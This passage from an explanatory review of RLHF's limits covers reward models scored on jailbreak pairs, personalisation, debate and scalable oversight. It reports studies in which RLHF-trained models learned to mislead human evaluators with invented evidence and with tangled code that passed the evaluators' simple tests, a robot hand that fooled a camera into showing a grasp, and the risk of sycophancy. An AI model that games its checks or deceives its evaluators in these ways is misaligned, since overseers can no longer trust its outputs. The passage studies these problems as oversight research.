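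The researchers tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, mixing the helpfulness and harmlessness data without labelling which was which. They then had the reward models score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs. The better of two distributional models did so in 32.1% of pairs when they were ranked by average score, but in only 13.4% when they were ranked by cautious score. With the cautious score, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from caution, not from modelling disagreement alone. The researchers did not train a chatbot on these rewards, so the effect on its responses is unknown.

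A personalised reward uses information about the user as an input. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes a method that infers a user's tastes from a few of their comparisons and adjusts the reward to match. This suits users who prefer short answers, but it is riskier for users who like to hear that they are right, because it could increase sycophancy. Personalisation also does not help when one output affects many people.

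Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences into decisions, offers other rules. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) maximises the reward of the worst-off group and reports large gains for minority groups without losses for the majority. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy to win comparisons against any alternative policy. In the example above, it would choose the short answer whether or not the data included the long one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that this approach has a better worst-case guarantee for average benefit than RLHF or DPO. Each rule embodies a view of fairness, and mathematics cannot determine which view a developer should adopt.

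### Can people judge what they cannot check?

People can agree on a judgement and still be wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to detect, using two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote short programs.

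The researchers trained both models with PPO. They tried two learned rewards for the questions: a general one based on users' votes on the website Chatbot Arena, and one based on people's evaluations of similar arguments. They had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own.

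Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often they were wrong overall and how often they accepted an incorrect output.

| Task and reward | All errors, before → after | Incorrect outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
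| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the models' outputs after the models were trained, but the models were hardly more often correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed all the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs, so carelessness does not explain the change.

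When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward seems to be the cause, not PPO. The time limits also matter, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps fifteen minutes' reading, and evaluators with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. But Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries even with no time limit.

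### Can AI systems help people to judge?

One response is to give evaluators an assistant that looks for mistakes. OpenAI trained a model to do this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). The model found more bugs in code than human reviewers did, but it also reported some that did not exist. People working with the model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. This should help if exposing a false argument is easier than discovering the truth unaided. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used the same passages and questions as Wen and colleagues, but did not let the judges read the passages. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found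 that debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19 more accurately than advice from a single AI system did, even when they began with sceptical views.

When AI helps people make judgements, the form of the help matters. *Human–AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people checking facts with an AI assistant. They relied on it too much when they saw its verdict and explanation, but their trust was better placed when they saw only the evidence it had found.

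These experiments do not show that assistance will keep working as models improve. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) used games between language models to estimate how well a weaker system can supervise a much stronger one. When the gap in ability was 400 points on the rating scale used in chess, supervision succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game and less than 14% in three other games. Games between models are only a rough guide to human supervision, but the results suggest that the size of the gap matters as much as the method.

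### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the more basic assumption that human values amount to preferences and that a system is aligned if it satisfies them. It argues that people form preferences from reasons and values such as honesty, loyalty or beauty, and that they cannot always weigh these against each other.

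A single score cannot represent a choice in which neither option is better and the two are not equal. Suppose someone cannot say whether a career abroad or staying near an ageing parent is better. A slightly higher salary improves the job but does not settle the question. If the two options had equal scores, any improvement to one would make it the better choice. A reward model must therefore represent a hard choice as a near tie, and an assistant trained on it may recommend an option when it would do better to help the person think.

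Preferences also change, sometimes because of the system that is supposed to satisfy them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction partly creates preferences as well as revealing them. A system could then score well on satisfaction either by giving people what they want or by changing what they want, and the score would not distinguish the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that correcting for this requires judging which changes are legitimate, and that preferences alone cannot settle that question.

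The meaning of a comparison also depends on the question asked. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. Their answers would be evidence of what they enjoy, but not of whether the chatbot should reproduce them once authors' interests are also considered.

The best defence of RLHF is that it doesn't require preferences to be a complete theory of value. Labellers usually answer a narrower question, such as which response follows the instructions better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that such comparisons can be useful data about a standard that people have chosen for other reasons. They also accept a single score for limited tasks in which people are willing to trade one quality against another. Choosing the more faithful of two pictures of a green rabbit is such a task. Ouyang and colleagues similarly claim only that their method can align a model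 with a specific group of people for a specific application.

This defence works less well for a general assistant, which advises on health, money and family disputes as well as formatting. For such assistants, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose standards suited to their role and negotiated by the people they affect. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) tried a version of this, asking about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and was about as capable. But the vote still had to combine people's preferences, though about general rules rather than individual responses. Someone also has to judge whether each response follows those rules.

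### Which problems can better practice fix?

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could address, and fundamental ones, which would require a different method or additional safeguards. They count unrepresentative labellers, careless mistakes and evaluators who see too little as tractable. The last problem arose in an experiment where a robot hand learned to move between the camera and an object, because on a flat screen this looked like grasping it. A second camera angle might have shown that the hand was not holding the object.

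"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" classifies three problems as fundamental, meaning that better practice can reduce them but not eliminate them: people struggle to judge very hard tasks, evaluators can be misled, and it is difficult to represent one person's values, or a whole society's, with a single reward. The paper describes the boundary of this category as soft, and where it falls depends partly on what counts as RLHF. Personalised rewards avoid using a single reward for everyone but are still learned from comparisons. In debate, a human still gives the final verdict, so evaluators may be harder to mislead but can still be misled.

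Casper and colleagues recommend addressing the fundamental problems by combining RLHF with other safety measures that fail in different ways. This is difficult if the other measures rely on the same judgements. An AI judge trained on human preferences may share the evaluators' weaknesses, and a developer who reads a sample of outputs can miss the same convincing errors. Some tests therefore need problems whose answers the developer has established independently, as Wen and colleagues did.
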